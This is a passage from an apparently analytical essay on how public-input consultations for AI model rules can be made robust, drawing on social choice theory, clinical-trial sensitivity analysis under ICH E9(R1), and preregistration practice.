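On average, S rose by 0.101. It rose by 0.141 on seven issues that had received little public attention, mostly electricity policy in Texas, but did not rise (−0.006) on three prominent ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. S rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among those who knew less. Agreement on first choices fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so discussion did not generally make people agree about what to do. However, according to PoliSciData, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021) found that deliberation among strongly opinionated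 participants can produce irrational group preferences, which is a worry for the contested topics on which developers most want public input.

The polls are weaker evidence against Riker's argument than the averages suggest. All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner before anyone deliberated, so there were no cycles for deliberation to remove. Ingham makes this objection to a related experiment. The winner also changed on eight of the thirteen issues. In a poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, new wind or solar plants beat every alternative before the weekend of deliberation, and energy conservation did so afterwards. Participants' scores on factual questions rose from 44 to 64 per cent in between, so the later result is probably the better one. But each result looked stable on its own, and an organiser who found no cycle in one set of answers would still not know whether people would give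 the same answers after more information or discussion.

Patty and Penn (2014) accept the impossibility results and build on them. They hold that governing involves trade-offs between conflicting goals, and that a decision is legitimate only if someone can explain the trade-off. They argue that there is always some choice that can be explained this way, though not every choice can be. Nou, reviewing their book, quotes their view that the impossibility theorems are what make reasons necessary in democratic government. In the example, the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chen balance perfectly, so the reason for a choice must come from something other than the rankings. An organiser who chooses "several sides" might say that it gives users the most to work with, and participants could dispute that. Huang and colleagues gave this sort of reason for their cutoff, which justifies the choice without showing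 that the public wanted exactly those principles.

Ingham also does without a single popular will. A majority can have control over an outcome if its members, acting together, could secure or prevent it, and several majorities can have such control at once. In *Social Choice and Popular Control*, Ingham (2016) presents a formal model in which majorities keep control over elected officials even when no option beats all the others. Ingham's *Rule by Multiple Majorities* develops the idea into a general theory of popular control. Ana, Ben and Chen, for example, can form three majorities of two. Each pair might have the power to get its way if it acted together, though the three pairs could not all do so at the same time.

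### Menu effects without a cycle

Most of this debate is about cycles, yet a menu can change the winner even when one option beats all the others. This can happen in the standard way of training a model on human feedback. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which response people prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, the usual method ranks responses by a version of the Borda count:

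Borda(y) = average of P(y preferred to y′) over the responses y′ on the menu

Suppose 60 of 100 people rank response A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. C is a slightly worse rewording of B. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as one half, the scores are as follows.

| Response | Menu of A and B | Menu of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| C | – | 0.30 |

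A wins on the first menu and B on the second, although nobody changed their mind and 60 people still prefer A to both B and C. Adding C changed the winner because it gave B a response to beat that nobody prefers to B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models are especially likely to create this problem, because their output concentrates on a few typical answers in many wordings. The fix may be fairly simple in this case. Some developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which in effect counts how many contests each response wins, and A wins on both menus under that rule.

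The group-aware consensus score that Anthropic's organisers used assigns each statement its own number, so its rankings cannot cycle, and adding a duplicate does not help another statement as long as the opinion groups stay the same. But a statement left off the menu gets no score. Even if Mackie is right that cycles are rare, a developer still needs to know how much its menu affected the result.

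### What three views of authority ask of stability

On a purely procedural view, a decision has authority because people made it by a fair procedure, and there is no independent right answer for it to match. Ingham finds an early example in Thomas Hobbes, for whom the will of the people in a democracy is whatever the majority of the assembly enacts. If two friends agree to toss a coin for the last ticket, the loser has no complaint, even though a second toss might have gone the other way. So on this view a result need not be stable to have authority. But Ana could reasonably object that the procedure was unfair if the organiser had looked at the rankings before choosing the order of votes.

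On an epistemic view, a procedure has authority partly because it tends to get things right. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that democratic procedures must do better than chance, in a way that all qualified points of view can accept. Condorcet gave the best-known mathematical support for this view. If 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, and judge independently, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This result assumes that the two options are already fixed, and adding more people does not correct a bad menu.

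Instability puts a limit on how reliable such a process can be. Suppose that exactly one answer to a question is right, that organisers could use any of several defensible designs, and that f is the share of designs that lead to the most common answer. The designs that give the right answer cannot be more numerous than those that give the most common one, so

average accuracy ≤ f

If 12 of 20 menus led to a rule that lets the model state political opinions and 8 led to a rule against it, the process would be right at most 60 per cent of the time on that question, however many people voted. Shimao and colleagues measured the fragility of committees of language models as 1 − f, which translates directly into this limit. Stability does not guarantee accuracy, since all 20 menus could lead to the same mistake. Instability also matters less where several answers are about equally good. For Estlund,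 a procedure's authority depends on how it generally performs, so one unstable result would not destroy that authority, but frequent unstable results would.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that because people disagree about what justice requires, a society can publicly treat them as equals only by giving each an equal say. On his account, anyone who overrides the outcome puts their own judgement above everyone else's. People who vote equally on a list someone else chose have less than an equal say, and the instability of the result helps show how much less. Control of the menu gives the organiser little power over the rule if every defensible menu leads to the same one, but much more if the results vary widely. The organiser could give up that power, for instance by drawing the order of votes by lot, but the result would be no more stable. Opinion, sides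 and declining would each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and nobody would control which won.

On the equal-power view, stability also cannot be the only test, because an organiser that ignored participants and published its own rules would get the same result from every menu. Ingham's idea of control suggests a second test, whether a majority that objected could have changed the outcome. A process needs to respond to participants' views without being sensitive to the organisers' choices.

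### When the developer writes the menu, counts the votes and owns the model

An AI developer that runs its own consultation writes or approves much of the menu, interprets the votes and then decides what to do with the model. Ingham describes a similar hypothetical regime in which anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do, and they all agree on what good policy is. Voters can only replace an official with another who has the same views, so citizens have no real influence on policy even though the elections are free. Someone who holds the procedural view would have to ignore who wrote the developer's list to accept free voting on it.

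Participants in the 2023 Anthropic experiment had more say than the voters in that regime because they could add their own statements. At the cutoff the organisers used, a little over a quarter of either opinion group could keep a statement out by not agreeing with it. Participants had less power to get a statement in, because their proposals first had to pass moderation. Participants in OpenAI's study, who ranked fixed responses, had less say than those in Anthropic's. In neither study could a majority require the company to adopt a rule. By contrast, Ingham argues that citizens in a direct democracy control policy even if cycles are common, because the law results from what they themselves do in the assembly.

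On the epistemic view, having the developer write the menu may make the answers more useful, because its staff know what the model can do and can write clear items. But if the same staff write every alternative menu, all the menus may lean the same way, and agreement between their results would be weak evidence of robustness. Menus written by people with different interests would make a better test.

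The equal-power view is the hardest for a developer to satisfy. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that a small number of people make many of the consequential choices in AI development. They argue that the public should also decide how much weight each group's preferences receive, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot override collective input with technical arguments. But someone must then design the council and write its agenda, which raises the same difficulty. A stability requirement partly addresses this by limiting how much any designer can influence the result through the design. It doesn't change who owns the model or settle the institutional question of whether outsiders should take over some of the developer's roles.

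### Losing authority or losing the right to a claim

Riker's claim that instability makes a result meaningless would apply to far more than consultations about AI. The order of amendments can affect what a parliament passes, and the electoral system affects who sits in it. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that most specialists have moved beyond early negative readings of the theorem and now study the trade-offs between procedures. If a result lost its authority because it depended on the procedure, every democratic decision among several options would be open to the same objection.

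Part of an unstable result is usually stable. Suppose the model could also mock the user for asking, and Ana, Ben and Chen all rank this last. Mockery loses to every other option, so it cannot win under any order of votes. The group has rejected mockery, and an organiser may say so on its behalf, even though the group has not chosen between an opinion, several sides and declining.

Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar position by another route. They regard the collective will as indeterminate and treat the output of AI-assisted consultations as a compass, which can help people find a direction but should not settle binding decisions. This is sensible advice for a public debate, where others can respond. It is harder to apply to training, because a principle trained into a model affects its users even if the developer calls the consultation only a guide. If the result was unstable, the developer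 has still used its control of the menu.

How much democratic authority an unstable result loses depends on who chose the menu. If participants, a lottery or an independent body chose it, instability mainly limits what organisers can claim. They can still say that these people preferred this principle from this list, but not that the public wants it. If the developer chose the menu and could have obtained a different rule from another defensible menu, the rule depends on the developer's choice as well as the public's votes, so public authority gives no one else a reason to accept it. The rule may still be good, and may be better than what the company would have written alone, but the developer has to defend it on other grounds.

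A robustness threshold sets how stable a result must be before a developer may make a claim in the public's name, and that threshold should depend on the claim.

| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| "Participants preferred A to B on this list." | An honest count of the votes |
| "The public rejects A." | A fails on all, or nearly all, defensible menus that include it |
| "The public supports A." | A passes on all, or nearly all, defensible menus that include it or a close equivalent |
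| "The public puts A before B." | A also stays ahead of B when the menu or the voting rule changes |

A developer that trains a model on a principle because the public chose it relies on at least the third claim. If the developer also uses public votes to decide which of two conflicting principles should take priority, it relies on the fourth.

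## What clinical trial rules require of sensitivity analysis

Before a developer can test the claim that the public supports a rule, someone has to write down exactly what the claim refers to. Otherwise nobody can tell which other results would count against it. Drug regulators have detailed rules for this. A company seeking to sell a drug makes many choices in analysing its trial and presents one main result. Regulators expect the company to define in advance what it will measure, and then to try to overturn the result.

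The central text is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on technical rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) version, *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), took effect in July 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in May 2021 with *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Two texts from 2010 cover missing patient results, the problem behind many sensitivity analyses: the EMA's *Guideline on Missing Data in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (2010) and the US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010).

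### What a trial sets out to estimate

An estimand is a precise statement of the quantity a study sets out to estimate. Suppose a company tests a new painkiller against a placebo, and some patients in both groups also take other painkillers. The company could ask how much pain patients have after 12 weeks, whatever else they took, or how much they would have had if no other painkiller had been available. If patients on the placebo take far more of the other painkillers, the new drug will look weaker on the first question than on the second. Neither answer is wrong, because the two questions are about different quantities. ICH treats the questions as two estimands and expects the company to choose between them before it designs the trial.

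People usually count five attributes of an estimand. Three are the treatments to compare, the population of patients, and the variable measured for each patient. The fourth is how to handle intercurrent events, which are things that happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist, such as stopping the drug or dying. The fifth is the summary for the whole population, such as a difference between two averages.

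ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the painkiller because of side effects. Under a treatment policy strategy, the company still uses the patient's later pain score. Under a hypothetical strategy, it estimates the score the patient would have had without stopping, though ICH doubts this is of much interest when the drug itself caused the problem. A composite strategy counts stopping as a failure of the treatment, and a while-on-treatment strategy uses only the scores from before the patient stopped. A principal stratum strategy limits the question to patients who could tolerate the drug.

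The choice of estimand also determines which data count as missing. If nobody records a patient's pain after they stop treatment, the company has to make an assumption about it under the treatment policy estimand. Nothing is missing under the while-on-treatment estimand, which only uses pain recorded before the patient stops.

### Sensitivity and supplementary analyses

After defining the estimand, the company chooses a main estimator, the method that turns the data into a number. Every method relies on assumptions, some of which cannot be checked. ICH defines a sensitivity analysis as one that keeps the estimand and changes the assumptions. It uses the term "supplementary" for other analyses that help people understand the data, and regulators should generally give these less weight.

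In the painkiller trial, the company could assume that patients who dropped out did worse than those who stayed. If the drug's advantage then disappears, the main result depended on an assumption that may be false. But if the company asks instead how well the drug would work without other painkillers, a different number would not show that the first was wrong, because the two numbers are answers to different questions.

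The boundary is less clear in practice. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, list points on which an industry working group wants ICH to clarify its text. They found that people use "supplementary analysis" in three ways: for a different statistical method applied to the same estimand, for an analysis that changes at least one attribute of the estimand, or for background information, such as how many patients in each group took extra medication. They also found ICH's wording on intercurrent events ambiguous, and ask whether an event that another attribute already covers must still be listed explicitly.

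For sensitivity analyses, ICH prefers companies to change assumptions in a structured way, because if several change at once, it is hard to tell which one affected the result. The EMA adds that similar results from methods with the same or similar assumptions are not an adequate check. It also wants the main analysis to avoid any important bias in favour of the new drug, but no single method guarantees this. For example, one common method fills in a missing result with the patient's last recorded one. In Alzheimer's disease, where patients get worse over time, this makes a drug look too good if people on it drop out early. In depression, where patients often recover without treatment, it can make a drug look worse than it is.

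### A tipping-point example

A tipping-point analysis finds how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a trial's conclusion. Suppose a company assigns 400 patients to a drug and 400 to a placebo, and 100 in each group leave before the end. Of the 300 who remain in each group, 150 improve on the drug (50 per cent) and 120 on the placebo (40 per cent). The main analysis assumes that the missing patients improved at the same rate as the others in their group, so the drug leads by 10 percentage points.

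The National Research Council writes the average result of a group, μ, as

μ = π × μ₁ + (1 − π) × (μ₁ + Δ)

where π is the share of patients with a recorded result, μ₁ is their average and Δ is the gap between the missing patients and the others. The main analysis sets Δ to 0. The data contain no information about Δ, and a larger trial with the same drop-out rate would not provide any. The analyst can only try different values. The table leaves the placebo group alone and makes the outcomes of the missing drug patients gradually worse.

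| Missing drug patients who improve | Δ (percentage points) | Drug group overall | Lead over placebo | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 50.0% | 10.0 points | Yes |
| 42 of 100 | −8 | 48.0% | 8.0 points | Yes |
| 41 of 100 | −9 | 47.8% | 7.8 points | No |
| 10 of 100 | −40 | 40.0% | 0 | No |
| 0 of 100 | −50 | 37.5% | −2.5 points | No |

The result stops being significant when 41 of the missing patients improve instead of 50. Whether that is plausible depends on why they left. If most of them moved to another city, there is little reason to think they did worse. If they left because the drug was not helping, 41 may be optimistic. The drug's lead would disappear altogether if only 10 had improved, which is much harder to believe. Statistics can identify the tipping point, but only someone who knows the disease and the patients can judge whether the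 true number is likely to be below it.

The EMA also describes a worst-case analysis, which assumes that every missing patient on the placebo improved and no missing patient on the drug did. In the example, the success rate would then be 55 per cent on the placebo and 37.5 per cent on the drug. A result that survives this test is clearly robust to the missing data, but few trials with so many missing patients would survive it. The National Research Council treats missing data as a warning sign when their share is two to three times the difference in success rates. In the example, 25 per cent of the data are missing and the difference is 10 points.

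### No numerical pass mark

None of these texts specifies how many sensitivity analyses a result must pass. The EMA sets no maximum for missing data. It does not expect every sensitivity analysis to be statistically significant, but if some give a markedly smaller effect, the company must discuss what that means for the trial. ICH requires inferences to be robust but sets no numerical threshold. Trials designed to show that two treatments are equivalent do use a numerical margin, but it defines the trial's main conclusion, not how many alternative analyses must agree with it.

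The National Research Council recommended that each trial set its own minimum rate of complete data, based on what similar trials had achieved. It also recommended making sensitivity analysis a mandatory part of reporting, but listed how to turn such analyses into decision rules as a subject for further research. The FDA's 2017 draft of the addendum, *Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, states that the guidance is not binding and that companies may use another approach that satisfies the law.

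Regulators can judge the same trial differently, as they did with the blood thinner rivaroxaban. In a trial of about 15,500 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, 8.9 per cent of those on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, against 10.7 per cent on placebo. More than a tenth of the patients had incomplete follow-up, several times the 1.8-point difference between the groups. Unrecorded events among those patients might have cancelled the drug's advantage, which is the possibility a tipping-point analysis tests. In 2012 an FDA advisory committee voted six to four against approving this use, with one abstention, and the missing data were a central concern. The FDA rejected the application that year and twice more, in 2013 and 2014, although the company had by then traced many of the missing patients. The EMA approved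 a low dose for a narrower group of patients in 2013, largely on the evidence of the same trial.

Agreeing on a primary estimand with regulators in advance does not always settle the matter either. Fletcher and colleagues report that some companies had done so, but the regulators then asked for another estimand during the review and gave it priority. Fletcher and colleagues asked ICH in December 2025 for an official set of questions and answers. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), the Swiss regulator's account of ICH's June assembly, mentions no change to E9(R1). According to the EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025), the agency planned to start revising its missing-data guideline in 2026 to align it with the addendum.

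### An estimand for a public-input process

An estimand, as ICH defines it, compares outcomes for the same patients under different treatments. A public-input process usually describes what people think and involves no treatment, so the ICH framework only partly applies. Organisers can still specify the same kinds of detail before they start.

| Attribute | Painkiller trial | Public-input process |
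|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Adults with chronic back pain | Adults living in the United States |
| What they receive or judge | The new drug or a placebo | The rule that a model should present several sides when a user asks for its view on a contested political question |
| What the researchers record | Pain score after 12 weeks | "Agree", "disagree" or "pass", after a short explanation of the rule |
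| Events that complicate the record | The score counts whatever else the patient took | A pass counts as not agreeing; people who leave early count as the voters they would have been |
| Summary | Difference between the average scores | Share of the whole population that agrees |

Each line rules out something organisers might otherwise do without noticing. The first would have been a problem for Huang and colleagues, whose recruitment filter left out people who don't follow AI. Their result describes all US adults only if those people would have voted much as the participants did.

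How organisers count passes can decide whether a rule is adopted. Suppose that in each of two opinion groups 85 per cent agree with a statement, 5 per cent disagree and 10 per cent pass. If a pass counts as not agreeing, the group-aware consensus score is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, just below Huang and colleagues' threshold of 0.723. If passes are left out, agreement in each group is 94 per cent and the score is 0.89, well above the threshold. The first calculation estimates support among everyone, and the second estimates support among those with a view. Organisers who choose between them after seeing the scores can therefore decide whether the statement passes the threshold.

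People who leave early are more like a trial's missing patients, and tipping-point analysis works for them almost unchanged. Suppose 87 per cent of voters in each group agree with a statement, for a score of 0.757, but a fifth of each group left before voting on it. The statement falls below the threshold if fewer than about 77 per cent of those who left would have agreed. A gap of ten points is plausible if people left because they disliked the statements, and less so if they ran out of time. The National Research Council suggests contacting a sample of the patients who dropped out of a trial. Organisers of a consultation could do the same, probably more cheaply, since they would need only one more vote from each person.

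Most of the missing votes in a long Polis conversation arise because each person votes on only some of the statements. The routing formula that selects those statements is public. This gives organisers an advantage over drug researchers, who rarely know exactly why a result is missing and cannot check their guesses against the data. But the formula does not explain why one person stops after ten votes and another continues to a hundred.

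The EMA's rule against bias in favour of the new drug is harder to apply to public input on AI training. In a drug trial, everyone knows which result the company wants. An AI developer may not mind which of two rules the public prefers, or may have a preference that outsiders cannot see. When the preference is known, organisers could choose assumptions that work against it. For example, they could count everyone who left early as not agreeing with statements adapted from the developer's own constitution.

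Some changes to the design of a public input process are sensitivity analyses, and others are supplementary analyses. Refilling the missing votes under another assumption is a sensitivity analysis, and so is repeating a merging step with a second team that follows the same instructions. Replacing group-aware consensus with a simple average is supplementary, because it changes the summary and therefore the estimand. If the two scores rank the statements differently, that may only mean that broad support and total support are different things. An organiser could use this distinction to avoid every test, by defining the estimand so narrowly that any other design would estimate something else. For example, "support for these 275 statements, under this score, in this conversation" is a clear estimand, but no second conversation could contradict it.

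ICH partly closes this gap by fixing the order of decisions. The trial's purpose determines the estimand, which determines the method, so a company should not work backwards from the data it happens to collect. For public input, the purpose depends on the claim the developer wants to make. If the developer intends to say that the public supports a rule, its estimand cannot be about one list.

### Whether a new menu is a new question

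The menu is the hardest design choice to classify. On one view, it is a measuring instrument. People have a preference about how a model should behave, and two menus that measure the same preference should give the same result. On the opposing view, people can only compare the options they see, so votes on different menus answer different questions, and a difference between the results proves nothing.

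An invented example shows what depends on this. A user asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The model could refer the user to a doctor without discussing the matter ("refer"), say how to stop without any warning ("answer"), or explain the risks and then urge the user to talk to a doctor ("explain"). One hundred people have these preferences:

| Ranking, best to worst | People |
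|---|---|
| Explain, refer, answer | 45 |
| Refer, explain, answer | 25 |
| Answer, explain, refer | 20 |
| Explain, answer, refer | 10 |

One organiser offers only "refer" and "answer". "Refer" wins by 70 to 30, so the developer trains the model to decline such questions and send people to a doctor. Another organiser also offers "explain". Although nobody's preferences have changed, "explain" is the first choice of 55 people and beats "refer" by 75 to 25, so the developer trains the model to discuss the risks.

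If the estimand was the share of people who prefer "refer" to "answer", the result is stable, because both menus give 70 per cent. The win for "explain" concerns a different question and does not count as a failure. But if the estimand was the response people would most like the model to give, the disagreement between the menus is a failure. The first menu produced the wrong estimate because it left out the most popular response, and the developer trained its model on a result that three-quarters of these people would have rejected in favour of "explain".

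ICH's distinction between missing and irrelevant data fits this case well. The first process collected no opinions about "explain". Those opinions are irrelevant to the comparison of "refer" with "answer", but missing for the question of what people want most. An unlisted option therefore resembles a drop-out, and the tipping-point question is how popular it would have to be before "refer" stopped being the best choice. More than half of people would have to prefer it, which was quite plausible here because both listed options were extreme.

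But the analogy fails in the worst case. In a trial, the worst case is that no missing patient improved, whereas nobody can list every response a model might give. For almost any winning rule, someone could imagine a version that a majority would like better. No process could therefore pass a test against every possible menu, so the estimand needs a limited range of menus.

Sometimes a new menu changes the question people are answering. They might reasonably reject a rule about reporting illegal activity for a 2023 chatbot, which could not follow it, but support the same rule for a model that can send e-mail. The two answers would not reflect a single preference, and the difference between them would not count against either process.

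A more sceptical objection is that people often have no settled view about AI behaviour and form one while reading the options. They would then have no preference independent of the menu for a second menu to measure. This may be true of many topics, but it does not help a developer that wants to say what the public supports. Two menus might disagree because one measured people's views poorly, in which case the developer should not trust its first result, or because people had no settled view, in which case there was no public preference for the rule to reflect. Either way, the developer cannot present the rule as the public's choice.

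The timing of the decision matters too, because an organiser who sees two menus produce different results will be tempted to claim that the questions were different. ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can reduce its credibility. The EMA lets companies add sensitivity analyses when the pattern of missing data is unexpected, but it does not expect these to rescue a failed trial. Organisers of a public-input process could likewise state, before anyone votes, which changes to the menu would leave the question the same.

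They would also have to make those changes informative. Ten menus that one language model writes from slightly different prompts probably share the same blind spots, much like statistical methods with the same assumptions. And if the second menu also uses a new voting rule and new participants, it will be unclear which change caused a different result. Changing one thing at a time costs more because each new menu needs new votes.

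For the chatbot and the medicine, the organisers could then write an estimand that includes the menu as a sixth attribute. The estimand would be the response that most US adults would prefer to each of the others if everyone ranked them after a short explanation. This would have to hold on any menu that includes the main responses proposed by participants, doctors and the developer's critics. A menu with only "refer" and "answer" would not qualify, so its result could not support the claim. If two qualifying menus produced different winners, that would count as a failure.

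## Fixing design choices before the input is collected

Suppose a developer wants to show that the public supports a rule allowing a model to state political opinions. Organisers could use any of 20 defensible menus, and 12 of them would lead to that rule. If the organisers pick five menus at random, all five will lead to the rule only about 5 per cent of the time (792 of the 15,504 possible sets of five). If they run all 20 and report five of the 12, they can truthfully write that the rule passed every check they describe, and readers could not tell that report from one in which five randomly chosen menus all led to the rule.

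Organisers can select favourable results without meaning to deceive anyone. They might dismiss a menu of options as badly written after it produced a conflicting result, when they would never have examined it as closely if the result had agreed. Preregistration means publishing the design and analysis plan, with a date, before collecting the data. Readers can then compare the checks organisers promised with those they reported.

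### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medical researchers once had a similar freedom to choose which outcome to report. A useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 per cent, and they could report that one as the trial's primary outcome. A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers declare their primary outcome in advance.

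Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and 2 (8 per cent) found such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found significant benefits on other cardiovascular outcomes. Without a declared primary outcome, the researchers might have built their papers around these, and Kaplan and Irvin think the later results could then have looked much like the earlier ones.

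Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show that registration caused the drop. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons do not explain it. But ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, so many of them probably registered after they had begun. The drop may also be unusually steep. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The 12 trials are still good evidence that when the planned result fails, researchers often have another positive result to choose from.

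Registration does less to address honest differences in method. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the teams' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained the spread. Some of it may come from the question, which teams could read as asking about any difference in red cards or only about referee bias. A clear estimand would have removed that ambiguity.

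Silberzahn and colleagues note that preregistration would not have prevented the spread in results, since each of the 29 teams could have registered a defensible plan and their results would still have differed. Organisers who register one design can no longer pick a convenient result, but they do not learn whether another design would have changed it. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports the researchers' recommendation that people who cannot recruit many teams run every defensible analysis themselves. Organisers of public input therefore have a reason to register the alternative designs along with the main one.

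Researchers often depart from their registered plans without telling readers. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked the preregistered studies in all *Psychological Science* articles published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the 27 studies, two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four manuscripts (28 per cent) either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

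A case from psychology also shows that claims of preregistration can be wrong. In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues reporting that new findings replicated at a high rate when researchers used practices such as preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted it in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The investigation followed a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, according to Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retraction notice, as quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the article had stated that they were preregistered. The notice also mentions choosing outcome measures with knowledge of the data.

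The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration makes findings more reliable, but it doesn't show that preregistration has no such effect. The latest large replication project doesn't settle the question either. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that 151 of 274 claims (55 per cent) replicated, but the claims came from papers published from 2009 to 2018, when few researchers in these fields preregistered. For public input, a developer's statement that it preregistered a process means little unless somebody compares the plan with the report.

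### What organisers would register

A useful plan must cover each decision organisers could otherwise make after seeing the votes. The 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much of this is already normal practice.

| Item | What organisers would write down | The 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who may take part, how to recruit them, how many, and when to stop | Quotas and screening questions, settled after pilots |
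| Seed statements | The full list, and who wrote each one | 21 statements, ready before the first participant arrived |
| Generating model | Exact version, prompt, number of outputs, and the rule for discarding any | None; people wrote all the statements |
| Moderation rules | Grounds for removal, and which rewordings are allowed | Criteria ready in advance, following Polis guidelines |
| Voting rule and cut-off | Formula, treatment of passes, number of opinion groups, cut-off | Polis's standard score, and a cut-off with no "true" reference point |
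| Alternative designs | Every design to run, and which results would count against a rule | None; sensitivity analyses left to future work |
| Margin | How far two results may differ and still count as the same | None |
| Consequence of failing | What the developer will do with a rule that fails | None |

The cut-off has no correct value that outsiders could check it against, which is a reason to register it in advance. When several values are equally reasonable, only early registration can show that the organisers did not pick the one whose results they liked. Huang and colleagues tied their cut-off to the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, a rule they could have announced before anyone voted. This would still have left some room for judgement, because two people had to divide the public's statements into ideas. "The AI should be kind, honest, and helpful" could count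 as one idea or three. Counting it as three reaches the quota of 95 ideas sooner and raises the cut-off, unless the same finer count also raises the quota. A registered plan would therefore need instructions for counting, with examples.

Huang and colleagues also published their votes and code. This partly replaces registration, because outsiders can apply another cut-off or voting rule to the same votes, and the organisers cannot hide an awkward result. It does not help with designs that need new votes, such as a second list of seed statements, because nobody outside the team would know about a failed attempt.

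When a model writes the items, the exact prompt matters, since Shimao and colleagues found that rewording a case could change what a committee of models recommended. OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of how a model produced the four responses that participants ranked. A registered prompt and selection rule would have settled which account was right. The organisers should also save the outputs, because a developer may withdraw the model version before anyone tries to generate them again.

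Organisers also need a rule for wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the validity of the human judgements used in AI training, suggests that people may agree to different degrees with "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which it treats as logically equivalent. It proposes testing such pairs but reports no result for this one. Huang and colleagues reasonably let people vote on plain statements, which participants found clearer than instructions to a model, but then reworded them as instructions after the vote. Organisers could register the conversion template and show the two versions of some statements to different participants, which would reveal before training whether support depends on the wording.

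A limited search found no preregistered public-input process on AI behaviour. The nearest example is a preregistered survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. They asked 1,850 people in Germany whether they would take part in deliberation facilitated by humans or by AI, and how good they expected it to be. The survey measured attitudes and produced no rules for a model. The researchers did follow good practice by disclosing that they had departed from their plan in how they defined high education.

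### What organisers cannot fix in advance

Organisers can register rules for deciding which statements to remove, even though they cannot register the decisions themselves before participants have written anything. In 2023, the organisers had to decide what to do with 1,127 statements. Huang and colleagues' moderation criteria were rules of this kind, but the criterion "irrelevant" left room for judgement. They used it to remove the statement that the AI should be up to date with all current events, reasoning that a constitution cannot supply a model with news. A tighter rule could require moderators to remove a statement only if no instruction could make the model follow it and two moderators independently agree.

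Organisers can also set rules for merging statements before they collect input. One rule could require a merged statement to keep every subject named in the originals. In 2023 this would have preserved the references to politics that disappeared when the organisers combined three statements about balance. Organisers can also prepare for technical surprises, for instance by committing to report both sets of results if Polis finds a different number of opinion groups when they recalculate from the final votes.

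The people who apply the registered rules may still be influenced by the votes, so blind curation hides the votes from them. Someone outside the editing team exports the statements in random order without scores. The curators merge and reword the statements under the registered rules, and no one attaches the votes until the list is published. Silberzahn and colleagues used two similar precautions. The people who coded players' skin tone from photographs did not know the research question, and the teams rated one another's methods before seeing the results.

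Huang and colleagues selected statements by score before merging them, so the three people who did the merging knew that each statement had passed. Curators blind to the scores would have had to work through all 275 statements and would have needed a rule for scoring merged ones. If one original scores 0.74 and its near-duplicate 0.70, the merged version passes the 2023 cut-off only if it takes the higher score. Organisers could register either the higher or the lower score as the rule, or hold a second vote on the merged text, which would cost more but would also show whether people accept the new wording.

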